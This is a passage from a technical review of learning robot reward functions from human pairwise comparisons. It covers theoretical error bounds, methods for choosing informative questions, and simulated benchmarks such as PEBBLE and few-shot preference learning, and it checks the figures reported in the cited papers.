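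When that happens, the best fit gives knocking over the lamp a positive weight. The other labels don't contradict this, so the weight rises as far as the assumed limits allow. In the example, the weights must sum to zero and have a length of at most 2, which puts the lamp weight at about 1.36 when $n$ is large. The fitted reward then ranks option 1 first, and the robot ends up with −0.9 instead of 0.1. More labels make the smoothness weight more accurate but leave the 27% chance unchanged. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The fitted reward would still do well on held-out comparisons of the same kind, because almost all of them would be about smoothness.

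### Pessimism and coverage

Their remedy is to choose the option that does best under the least favourable weights still compatible with the labels. Option 3 is the reference point, with a score of 0. Options 1 and 2 depend on the lamp weight, which has only one label, so the compatible weights include clearly negative ones and both options score below 0. Option 4 depends only on the smoothness weight, and its score is about 0.1 minus a safety margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The program therefore picks option 3 when there are few labels, for a loss of 0.1, and option 4 when there are enough. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 labels, the loss under this pessimistic rule moved towards zero, while plain maximum likelihood kept failing.

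More generally, the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi^* - v)\big\rVert$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$, $\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy, and $v$ is a reference vector that the engineer can choose. The last factor measures coverage, and it is large if the best policy differs from the reference in a direction in which the compared pairs hardly vary. In the example it is about 1. If option 1 had been the best, it would have been about $\sqrt n$, which would cancel the benefit of collecting more labels.

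The comparisons only have to cover the best policy, not every policy the robot might try. If they don't, the same bound holds relative to any other policy, so the robot should do nearly as well as the best policy the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor. Their result for tasks with many steps assumes that the program knows the robot's dynamics.

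### If the Bradley–Terry model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores reproduces people's answers, the standard fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the learned reward even with unlimited labels. In Xing's example, the best fit wrongly puts B above A when people compare all three pairs equally often, but it puts A first if they compare B with C only half as often as the other two pairs.

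Pukdee and colleagues tested this with a small neural network and 16 artificial items. With 131,072 comparisons, the network's predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley–Terry model held, and by 6.6 points when it didn't. In both cases, the network's scores got steadily closer to the best-fitting ones.

### Margin and connectivity

When the model does hold, two properties of the data determine how many comparisons a correct ranking takes, according to Pukdee and colleagues. One is the margin, the true gap in reward between two items. The fitted reward orders a pair correctly as long as its error is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 1, people choose the better item 73% of the time, and fewer than 20 answers are typically enough to distinguish this from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence. With a margin of 0.1, they choose it 52.5% of the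 time, and distinguishing this from a coin toss takes about 1,500 answers. Mistakes on small margins do a robot little harm, because confusing two behaviours that differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1 in reward, although test accuracy counts that mistake the same as confusing two that differ by 1.

The other property is connectivity. For any two candidate rewards, we can divide how much they disagree about the compared pairs by how much they disagree about the items on which the reward will be tested. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates, and the error bound is inversely proportional to it. Suppose there are 16 clips, each with its own score. If people compare each clip only with the next one in a chain, the errors add up along the chain. Spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over all 120 pairs makes connectivity about 50 times higher.

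In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. They also trained reward models for chatbot answers on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same task, where accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The best dataset had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. Because all four datasets supplied the same number of comparisons, that number alone would not have predicted which was best.

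Asking for numerical scores might also get more out of each question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare fitting such scores directly with fitting the differences between scores given in the same context, which for a robot might be the same room. Taking differences removes anything that shifts all the scores in a room equally, such as a rater's generosity that day. But it discards information about features that vary only between rooms, and it can be noisier when informative pairs within a room are rare. Neither method always needs fewer labels. For flexible sets of candidate rewards, part of the error bound shrinks only as the number of contexts grows, so many more scores from one room may not replace scores from new rooms. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove their theorems for squared error on numerical scores and leave open whether the same trade-off holds for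 Bradley–Terry comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons during training

The coverage condition assumes a fixed dataset, but a robot that learns online has to generate informative behaviours itself. The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draws random weights in each round, with more spread in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. It then trains a policy for those weights, and a person compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. In the lamp example, this would soon produce more pairs that differ in whether the lamp falls.

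To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the version designed purely for exploration needs a number of rounds that grows as

$$\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features thus multiplies the guarantee by eight. One factor of $d$ is the price of drawing weights at random. Methods that search systematically for the most uncertain policies avoid it, but the search is computationally intractable. The result also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy for any weights it is given, and it doesn't count the robot time this takes.

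A second version collects trajectory pairs in batches and uses experimental design to choose the pairs that most increase the determinant of the matrix of feature differences. This roughly means shrinking the volume of the set of plausible weights. It stops requesting labels once it has gained as much information, by this measure, as it would have from labelling every pair once. Several people can label a batch at the same time, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

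The theorem for this version bounds the total reward lost during training. It doesn't guarantee fewer labels, and an earlier result by other researchers shows that in the worst case no method can reduce the number of labels by more than a constant factor. Even so, the version with experimental design scored highest and used far fewer queries than the others in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with computer-generated labels.

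### When the robot cannot observe the full state

All these bounds assume that the program can compute the features of every clip. If a camera can't show whether a mug is full, the program has to work with a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the observations and actions so far. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study what happens when the program computes these beliefs from an imperfect model of the world. Their bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts:

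$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{\kappa\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{too few labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{T\,\epsilon}{\sqrt\zeta}}_{\text{wrong beliefs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the trajectories, $\epsilon$ bounds the average error in the beliefs, and $\zeta$ is a stabilising term that the proof sets roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. More labels shrink only the first part. The other two stay at about $\sqrt\epsilon$ times task-dependent factors.

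A simple case shows that the error can persist, which an upper bound can't prove. Suppose the reward for moving a mug quickly is −1 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. In the clips that people compare, the evidence makes it 90% likely that the mug is full, but the program's model puts this at 50%. People's answers reflect an average reward of −0.9. To reproduce them with a probability of 0.5, the program has to set the reward for moving a full mug quickly to −1.8, and even unlimited labels would only make it more certain of that value. Zolnouri and Cayci estimate that the first part of the bound falls to the level of the others after a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon$. After that, improving the model of the world is likely to help more than asking further questions.

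Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee that belief errors stay small requires the hidden state to change fast enough for old mistakes to fade. A mug that stays full violates this condition, as do hidden properties such as an object's weight. They acknowledge that the condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic systems. The part of the proof about rewards still applies if the beliefs can be shown to be accurate in some other way.

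### Neural networks that learn from images

For a neural network, these bounds don't give a usable number of labels. Suppose an engineer keeps a pretrained image network fixed and learns only a weighted sum of its 512 outputs, using 500 labels, and the largest possible gap in return is 1. At 95% confidence, with $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the bound of Zhu and colleagues limits the typical error in a predicted gap to 5.2, while a program that always predicted a gap of zero would be off by at most 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require 1.3 million labels. Since simulated robots have learned from a few hundred labels, the bound must be very loose in those cases, probably because the rewards depend on far fewer than 512 independent weights.

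Training the whole network changes the features during the fit. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term for the curvature of the reward function that doesn't shrink with more labels. Removing that term is an open problem. Their pessimistic method is also hard to apply directly to a network, but engineers can approximate it by penalising policies that stray from the recorded behaviour.

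The results are more useful for deciding which comparisons to collect. With a fixed image network, an engineer can compute the feature differences of the labelled pairs and check whether the trained robot's behaviour varies in directions that those pairs don't. Connectivity applies to networks too, and Pukdee and colleagues compute it for small ones. In the box example, the rewards for size and for redness agree on every labelled pair, so if the test includes a large blue box, the connectivity is zero and the error bound is infinite however many labels are collected. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would separate these two rewards, but a flexible network can represent many others. Each misleading feature needs comparisons in which it varies separately from what the person wants.

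## Experiments on choosing which pair to show

The robotics experiments with the lowest label counts are those in which a designer lists a few features in advance and a program chooses each pair to learn as much as possible about the features' weights. In most of these studies, each person answered 10 to 150 questions. In one, people ranked only four clips.

### Each answer rules out half of the weights

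Let $\Phi(A)$ be the features of trajectory A, added up over its steps, and let $\psi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$. Someone with weights $w$ who never makes a mistake prefers A exactly when $w\cdot\psi > 0$. The answer therefore rules out the half of weight space on the wrong side of a boundary through the origin. Without noise, the length of $w$ doesn't affect the answers, so the program only has to find the direction of $w$.

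Suppose a robot arm's reward depends on two features, its speed and its distance from a vase. The weight vector could then point in any direction around a circle, a range of 360 degrees. The first answer leaves 180 degrees. If each later boundary cuts the remaining range in half, the next six answers leave 90, 45, 22.5, 11.3, 5.6 and 2.8 degrees, so seven answers are enough to narrow the direction to a range of about 3 degrees.

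Random questions are much slower, because a question only helps if its boundary crosses the remaining wedge. If boundaries are equally likely at every angle, only one in 18 crosses a wedge 10 degrees wide. On average, the remaining wedge is 45 degrees wide after seven random questions and 2.8 degrees wide after 127.

Each extra feature adds another angle to find, but an answer can still at best halve the space of possible directions. Narrowing the direction to a region 2.8 degrees across takes at least 13 answers with three features, 19 with four and 79 with fifteen. There may also be no pair of trajectories that halves the space, because the robot has to be able to perform both.

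People sometimes answer wrongly, so the program can only lower the probability of weights inconsistent with an answer rather than rule them out. A question that splits the candidates evenly yields one bit if the person is always right, but only 0.16 bits if they are right 73% of the time. At that rate, the seven bits in the example would take at least 44 answers.

The last few questions are even worse, because a question that cuts a narrow wedge in half compares two nearly tied options. Before the seventh answer, the true direction is at most 2.8 degrees from the boundary. If $w$ has length 1 and $\psi$ has length 2, the two returns differ by at most 0.1, so the answer is little better than a coin toss.

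### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, turned this geometry into a procedure that allows for noise. Their program begins with every weight vector of length up to 1 equally likely and then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a large sample of weight vectors from its current beliefs.
2. It searches for the two trajectories whose comparison would remove the most volume, where volume means the total probability before rescaling to 1.
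3. The person answers.
4. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer.

The second step solves

$$\max_{A,B}\; \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \succ B\mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B \succ A\mid w)]\,\big\}$$

The first term is the volume removed if the person picks A, and the second is the volume removed if they pick B. The formula uses the smaller of the two to protect against an unhelpful answer. Since $\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \succ B\mid w)]$ is the predicted chance that the person picks B, the formula favours pairs whose two answers are predicted to be equally likely.

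If the sampling and the search were perfect, asking three times as many questions as the best possible strategy would remove at least 95% as much volume as that strategy does. In practice, the search can miss the best pair because the program has to compute two physically possible motions from scratch.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five features: distance from the road's edges, lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. A program with hidden weights answered the questions. After 200 questions, the estimated weights were close to the hidden ones. The method learned faster than one that chose from a fixed set of pairs. It also beat a version that drew two weight vectors from its current distribution over weights and showed the best trajectory for each. This second comparison is stricter than one against random trajectories, because the competing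 version also uses earlier answers.

Participants each answered ten questions, starting from a reference set of beliefs. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that ten questions can capture individual taste.

### Questions people can answer

Volume removal can select questions that people can't answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, the method has the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They prove that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score, because every weight vector then predicts a 50–50 answer. They argue that the method works in practice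 only because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually gets stuck on some other pair.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

$$I = \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{program's uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

Here $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, which for two possible answers is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person finds obvious.

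| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Half the candidate weights favour A with 73% probability, half favour B with 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Half the candidate weights make A certain, half make B certain | 0.5 | 1 bit |

To compute the gain, the program draws $M$ weight vectors from its beliefs and evaluates

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{w} P(q\mid w)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(q\mid w)}{\sum_{w'}P(q\mid w')}$$

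This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on an abstract linear system and three simulated robots with four features each. One robot drove a car, one tossed an object into baskets, and one reached for an object past an obstacle. Across 100 random sets of true weights, information gain learned faster on all four tasks. The simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those chosen by volume removal, but only slightly fewer than to random questions. The paper compares learning speed only with volume removal, so it doesn't estimate how many fewer labels information gain needs than random questions.

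Fifteen people then took part for driving and tossing, and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. They answered 15 questions from each method, in mixed order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

Two additions reduced the burden further. Letting people answer "About Equal" reduced mistakes and sped up learning. The program can also stop by itself once no available question is expected to yield more information than the threshold set for it, such as 0.1 bits. The engineer has to set this threshold, which Bıyık and colleagues tuned on simulated users.

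In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) still call information gain the state of the art for rewards with few parameters and extend it to neural networks.

### Choosing ten questions at a time

The person has to wait while the algorithm finds the best pair. In Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, volume removal took 79 seconds per question for driving, or 3.3 hours for 150 questions. Producing ten questions at once reduced the total to about 14 minutes. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel, an advantage that active methods usually lose, according to Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

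The ideal batch maximises the joint entropy of its ten answers,

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_{10}} H(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_{10})$$

so that each question is hard to predict even given the answers to the others. But 500,000 candidate pairs form more than $10^{50}$ possible batches. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore score each pair separately, keep the best 200, and compare four ways of picking ten:

- **Greedy selection** takes the ten highest scores, which often belong to nearly identical questions.
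- **Medoid selection** groups the 200 pairs into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central pair of each.
- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same using only pairs on the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

On an abstract system whose features could vary freely, all four beat random questions but needed more answers than choosing one question at a time. Successive elimination came closest. On five simulated robots and vehicles, the computation times were:

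| Task | Features | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Car on a hill | 3 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming robot | 3 | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing robot | 4 | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison somewhat favours the batch methods, because they chose from trajectories computed beforehand, while the one-at-a-time method had to search for new ones. That search may also explain why the one-at-a-time method learned poorly on the lander and the tossing robot, as Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that it produced mediocre questions.

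Ten people then each answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe, sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 were enough for a reasonably stable result in the tossing task. No one answered randomly chosen questions for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the selection helped.

### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Information gain counts a bit about one weight the same as a bit about any other. Suppose a robot is unsure how much its owner values speed and how much they care about distance from the stove, and it will work in a room without a stove. A clear question about either gives one bit, but the answer about the stove won't change what the robot does.

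Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the engineer specify a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similarly two rewards behave. The program then chooses the question

$$\max_Q \sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]}$$

The formula gives the expected similarity of two weight vectors drawn at random from the program's beliefs after the answer. In the stove example, let each of the two weights be either high or low with equal probability, and let $f$ be 1 if two rewards rank all behaviours in the new room identically and 0 otherwise. Before any question, the expected similarity is 0.5. A clear answer about speed raises it to 1, while a clear answer about the stove leaves it at 0.5.

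Ellis and colleagues use three versions of $f$. The first measures how probable the answers implied by one reward would be under the other. The second turns each reward's returns on a fixed set of trajectories into probabilities and compares the two sets of probabilities. The third is the negative of the EPIC distance. The first two can use trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if people only compare trajectories from somewhere else.

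The tests of this method used simulated answers that agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. In the first test, the reward had 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the target environment. Two versions of the method beat information gain on both measures used, and each did best on its own measure. In the second test, a simulated arm had to learn where to hold a spoon while feeding a patient. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a different arm, the Jaco. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures.

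The paper reports an improvement of up to 85% "in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains", but doesn't link this figure to a specific measure. All its measures compare the learned reward with the true one, so the figure doesn't measure how much better a trained robot performs. The improvement is relative to choosing questions by information gain, not at random.

Ellis and colleagues discuss an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues. It looks for two plausible rewards where mistaking one for the other would hurt the robot's performance most, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. This method finds good trajectories sooner than information gain does, but it requires a program that can quickly compute the best trajectory for any reward. Ellis and colleagues also say that information gain has no known guarantee, although the 2019 paper offered a proof.

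### Letting a language model suggest the candidates

When a person will answer only a handful of questions, even choosing carefully among random behaviours may not help, because none of them may be close to what the person wants. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, have a language model propose the candidates. Their four-legged robot's policy takes five numbers as input: forward speed, body pitch, and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. They trained the policy beforehand on the whole range of these settings, so the robot can change gait without further training.

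A user describes the gait they want, such as "happy", and GPT-4 suggests several settings, guided by examples from an expert. The robot tries each setting, and the user ranks the resulting gaits. Ranking four gaits gives six comparisons. To get more training data, Clark and colleagues assume that any shorter stretch of a higher-ranked gait is also better than any shorter stretch of a lower-ranked one. If a gait lasts 100 steps and a stretch 50, this turns six comparisons into 15,000 but adds no human judgement. The program then fits the five numbers with the usual cross-entropy loss.

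In simulation, an expert set the correct numbers for five moods and a scripted teacher did the ranking. The mean squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for preference learning from randomly chosen gaits, and 0.821 for the language model alone. The paper's introduction gives the reductions as 53% and 62%, but these errors give 51% and 73%. Taking square roots doesn't explain the difference, since that gives 30% and 48%. The only table contains survey scores, so it doesn't show which figures are right.

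It is also unclear which of the two baselines did better. According to the text, preference learning with four ranked gaits often did worse than the language model alone, but on the reported averages it did better. Both could be true if the language model made a few large errors.

The combined method also did well with people. Eleven participants who watched videos chose its gaits in 76% of comparisons with the other methods. In a second study, five participants described gaits of their own and ranked four candidates. They rated the combined method's final gaits 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.0 for preference learning from random gaits and 3.9 for the language model alone. Letting them give the language model further instructions instead raised its score only to 4.2. Averages from five people are rough, but these agree with the larger study.

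### The alignment metric

Most of the earlier experiments measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the true weights $w$ and the estimated weights $\hat w$:

$$m = \frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \hat w\rVert}$$

Alignment is 1 when the learned and true reward weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is easy to compute and doesn't require training a policy, but a high value can make the vectors seem closer than they are. An alignment of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18 degrees between them.

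Papers also compute this score differently, so their results are not always comparable. Sadigh and colleagues averaged the cosine over all the weight vectors that remained plausible, while Bıyık and Sadigh first averaged the vectors and then took one cosine. If the plausible directions are spread evenly up to 60 degrees on either side of the true one, the first method gives 0.83 and the second gives 1.

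A more serious problem is that similar weights can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a robot's true weights are 1 for speed and −0.1 for each glass it breaks, and it learns 1 and +0.1. The alignment is 0.98. Now suppose the robot can either move at speed 1 and break five glasses, or move at speed 0.8 and break none. Under the true reward, breaking the glasses scores 0.5 and the careful option scores 0.8. Under the learned reward, breaking the glasses scores 1.5 and the careful option still scores 0.8, so the robot would break them. Bıyık and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the features so that they all vary equally under random actions, but the features may vary quite differently under a skilled robot's actions.

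Conversely, two sets of weights can have an alignment of 0 and still give every trajectory the same reward. This happens if two features always rise and fall together, and one set puts all its weight on the first feature while the other puts it all on the second. The error measure of Clark and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their robot uses whichever gait has the highest number, so an error in these numbers matters only if it changes which gait is highest.

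Computing the metric also requires the true weights, which no one knows for a real person. Merker and colleagues instead report the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that score highest under the learned reward, which is closer to what a user would notice.

### What a fixed list of features assumes

The experiments assume that the designer knows which features matter. If the feature list leaves one out, no number of answers can give it a weight, and the program will assign its influence to the listed features. Suppose the list includes speed but not distance from a vase. If the person prefers trajectories that stay clear of the vase, and those also happen to be slower, the program will give speed a negative weight. The alignment metric can't detect this mistake in simulation, because the hidden weights apply to the same list.

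The designer also decides what form each feature takes. In the driving task of Bıyık and colleagues, the speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and a target of 1. The answers can show how much a person cares about keeping to that speed, but not that they would rather drive at 0.8. In the tossing task, one feature is the distance to the closest basket, whichever basket that is. The program could still learn that some people preferred the red basket and others the green one, but only because other features, such as the length of the throw, happened to differ between the baskets.

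Adding every feature that might matter makes the search larger. Merker and colleagues gave a simulated arm four relevant features and four distractors, such as its distance from a banana. Learning started from ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. With standard information gain, the early questions served to correct false conclusions from these demonstrations. Merker and colleagues instead discarded what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features and had a language model judge which features were irrelevant, so that the irrelevant features' weights could start near zero. This raised the reward by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten.

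They also tried telling people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, these instructions and the corrected starting beliefs each improved the reward learned from ten questions, and combining them improved it further. The program was given the exact feature that the demonstrations had neglected, which made the participants' task easier than a real one. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of such instructions peaked early and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

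In these simulations, the program has the exact positions of the stove, the laptop and the person, whereas a robot with a camera would have to estimate them from images. Similar methods still suit some physical systems well. Researchers have used them to adjust the gait of exoskeletons, where the settings to be learned are few and known.

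## Simulated benchmarks with computer-generated labels

A neural network reward model doesn't require anyone to list the relevant features in advance, but it needs more comparisons. In 2017, simulated walking robots took several hundred comparisons. By 2021, researchers had moved on to robot arm tasks, some of which took tens of thousands. People wouldn't answer nearly that many, so programs called scripted teachers supplied the labels. Later methods needed fewer comparisons, mostly because they also used other information, such as the robot's unlabelled experience or labels from earlier tasks.

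### Seven hundred labels for walking and hopping

Christiano and colleagues began with eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as making a one-legged robot hop, a four-legged one run and an arm reach for a point. Each robot received a short list of numbers, such as joint positions and velocities, and the true reward was at most a quadratic function of its inputs. Each task had one run with 700 human labels, and five runs at each of 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher. With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged robot, where they worked better.

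Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no ready-made reward, labelling the comparisons themselves and judging the results by eye. With 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, the hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to move forward on one leg.

They then changed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 scripted labels per task. One change, asking all the questions at the start, led to the long rallies in Pong. It also gave poor results on the robotics tasks, because the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

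Another change was to train the reward model to predict each segment's exact total reward instead of which segment was better. Comparisons worked much better, even though they contain less information. This is probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact totals were hard to fit.

Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would save little money, because 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about \$25.

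### Reusing stored experience

Their robots learned only from fresh experience and then discarded it. This avoided relying on stored rewards, which go out of date as the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the robot can keep learning from everything it has done. The robot improves faster, so it presumably needs fewer questions about clumsy early behaviour.

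PEBBLE also makes the first questions more useful. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person comparing two clips of twitching can't express much. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before asking anything, with a reward for novelty:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the robot's memory, so a state unlike any the robot has visited earns the highest reward. As a result, the first clips show a range of movements.

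Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a simulated running cheetah, walker and quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite. With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method, given 2,100 labels, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. On the quadruped, recalculating old rewards improved performance substantially, and exploring first improved it further.

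Arm tasks took many more labels. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in six Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. One reason is that arm tasks have stages, so a teacher can't say where a block should go until the robot has learned to grasp it.

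When Lee and colleagues judged the comparisons themselves, they taught the hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 work used 900. They taught the quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. Neither behaviour has a score for comparing the quality of the two methods' results.

### Learning from unlabelled steps

Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, while the robot may record hundreds of thousands. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) also uses the unlabelled steps. Part of its reward network turns a state and an action into a vector, and this part is trained on every recorded step to predict the vector for the next state. A single linear layer then turns the state-action vector into a reward. Actions with similar outcomes should have similar vectors,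 so a label about one also affects the predicted rewards for the others.

Metcalf and colleagues built two versions. The distillation version trains the prediction to be close to the code of the actual next state, while the contrastive version trains it to identify the actual next state in a batch of candidates. They report results as a share of the reward received by a robot trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so a high figure reflects fast learning as well as a good final policy.

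With 50 labels, PEBBLE alone reached 0.21 on the walker, 0.38 on the quadruped and 0.35 on the cheetah. The distillation version raised these to 0.66, 0.65 and 0.63, and the contrastive version reached 0.62, 0.31 and 0.70. Both versions made large gains on the walker and the cheetah, but on the quadruped the contrastive version scored lower than PEBBLE alone.

The abstract goes further, stating that 50 labels achieve "the same performance as existing approaches with 500". On average, this is true only for the quadruped, and only with the distillation version. With 500 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.74 on the walker and 0.86 on the cheetah, higher than both new versions scored with 50. Individual runs varied by about 0.2, so the gap on the walker could be due to chance. The abstract also gives 83% for the quadruped with 50 labels, but the main results table lists that figure for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net.

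The gains were smaller on arm tasks. Successive observations in these tasks are so similar that the distillation version often gave every state the same code, which makes prediction trivial and the code useless. On the sweeping task with 10,000 labels, the contrastive version scored 0.47, compared with 0.28 for PEBBLE and 0.48 for SURF, which adds machine-made labels.

Metcalf and colleagues also trained on images. On one locomotion task, the contrastive version scored 0.53 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.36 with 500. But scores were lower throughout with images than with state vectors, and on some tasks, including the cheetah and sweeping, no version learned a reasonable policy from images.

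### Pretraining the reward on earlier tasks

A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer labels to learn about doors. Hejna and Sadigh, in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, using a technique called MAML. It looks for starting weights $\psi$ that solve

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

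where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $D_i$ contains the comparisons for earlier task $i$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The formula evaluates the loss after a gradient step on task $i$. It therefore favours weights that adapt quickly over weights that already fit every task moderately well. Each time new answers arrive, the program returns to these starting weights and refits the model to all the answers so far. A variant that simply continued training from its latest weights did worse.

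On six unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, this method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets and reached nearly 100% success on almost all of them. Hejna and Sadigh say PEBBLE needs 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250.

However, the pretraining used 10 kinds of task with 25 variations each and 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. If people had to provide those labels, the method, which saves 23,750 labels per new task, would need about 63 new tasks to make up for them. The method makes sense when people don't have to label the earlier tasks, for example because those tasks already have reward formulas.

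Pretraining narrows down the plausible rewards before the first question, which helps if the new task resembles the old ones but hinders learning otherwise. For example, the benchmark allows the robot to close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way with human labels. The pretrained model favoured taking hold of the handle first, which made the task harder. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward from scratch would be better for a very different task.

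Four users familiar with robot learning also tested the method on a reaching task, giving 48 answers for each policy. All four got better results with the pretrained reward than with PEBBLE. Performance declined only when a user agreed with the benchmark's reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from four users and one simple task.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

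*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) first trains a model to predict the results of the robot's actions. To choose an action, the program simulates many action sequences with this model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, generates variations on them and repeats. The discarded sequences are varied and already available, so the program uses them as clips. It shows the teacher the pairs of clips with the highest information gain.

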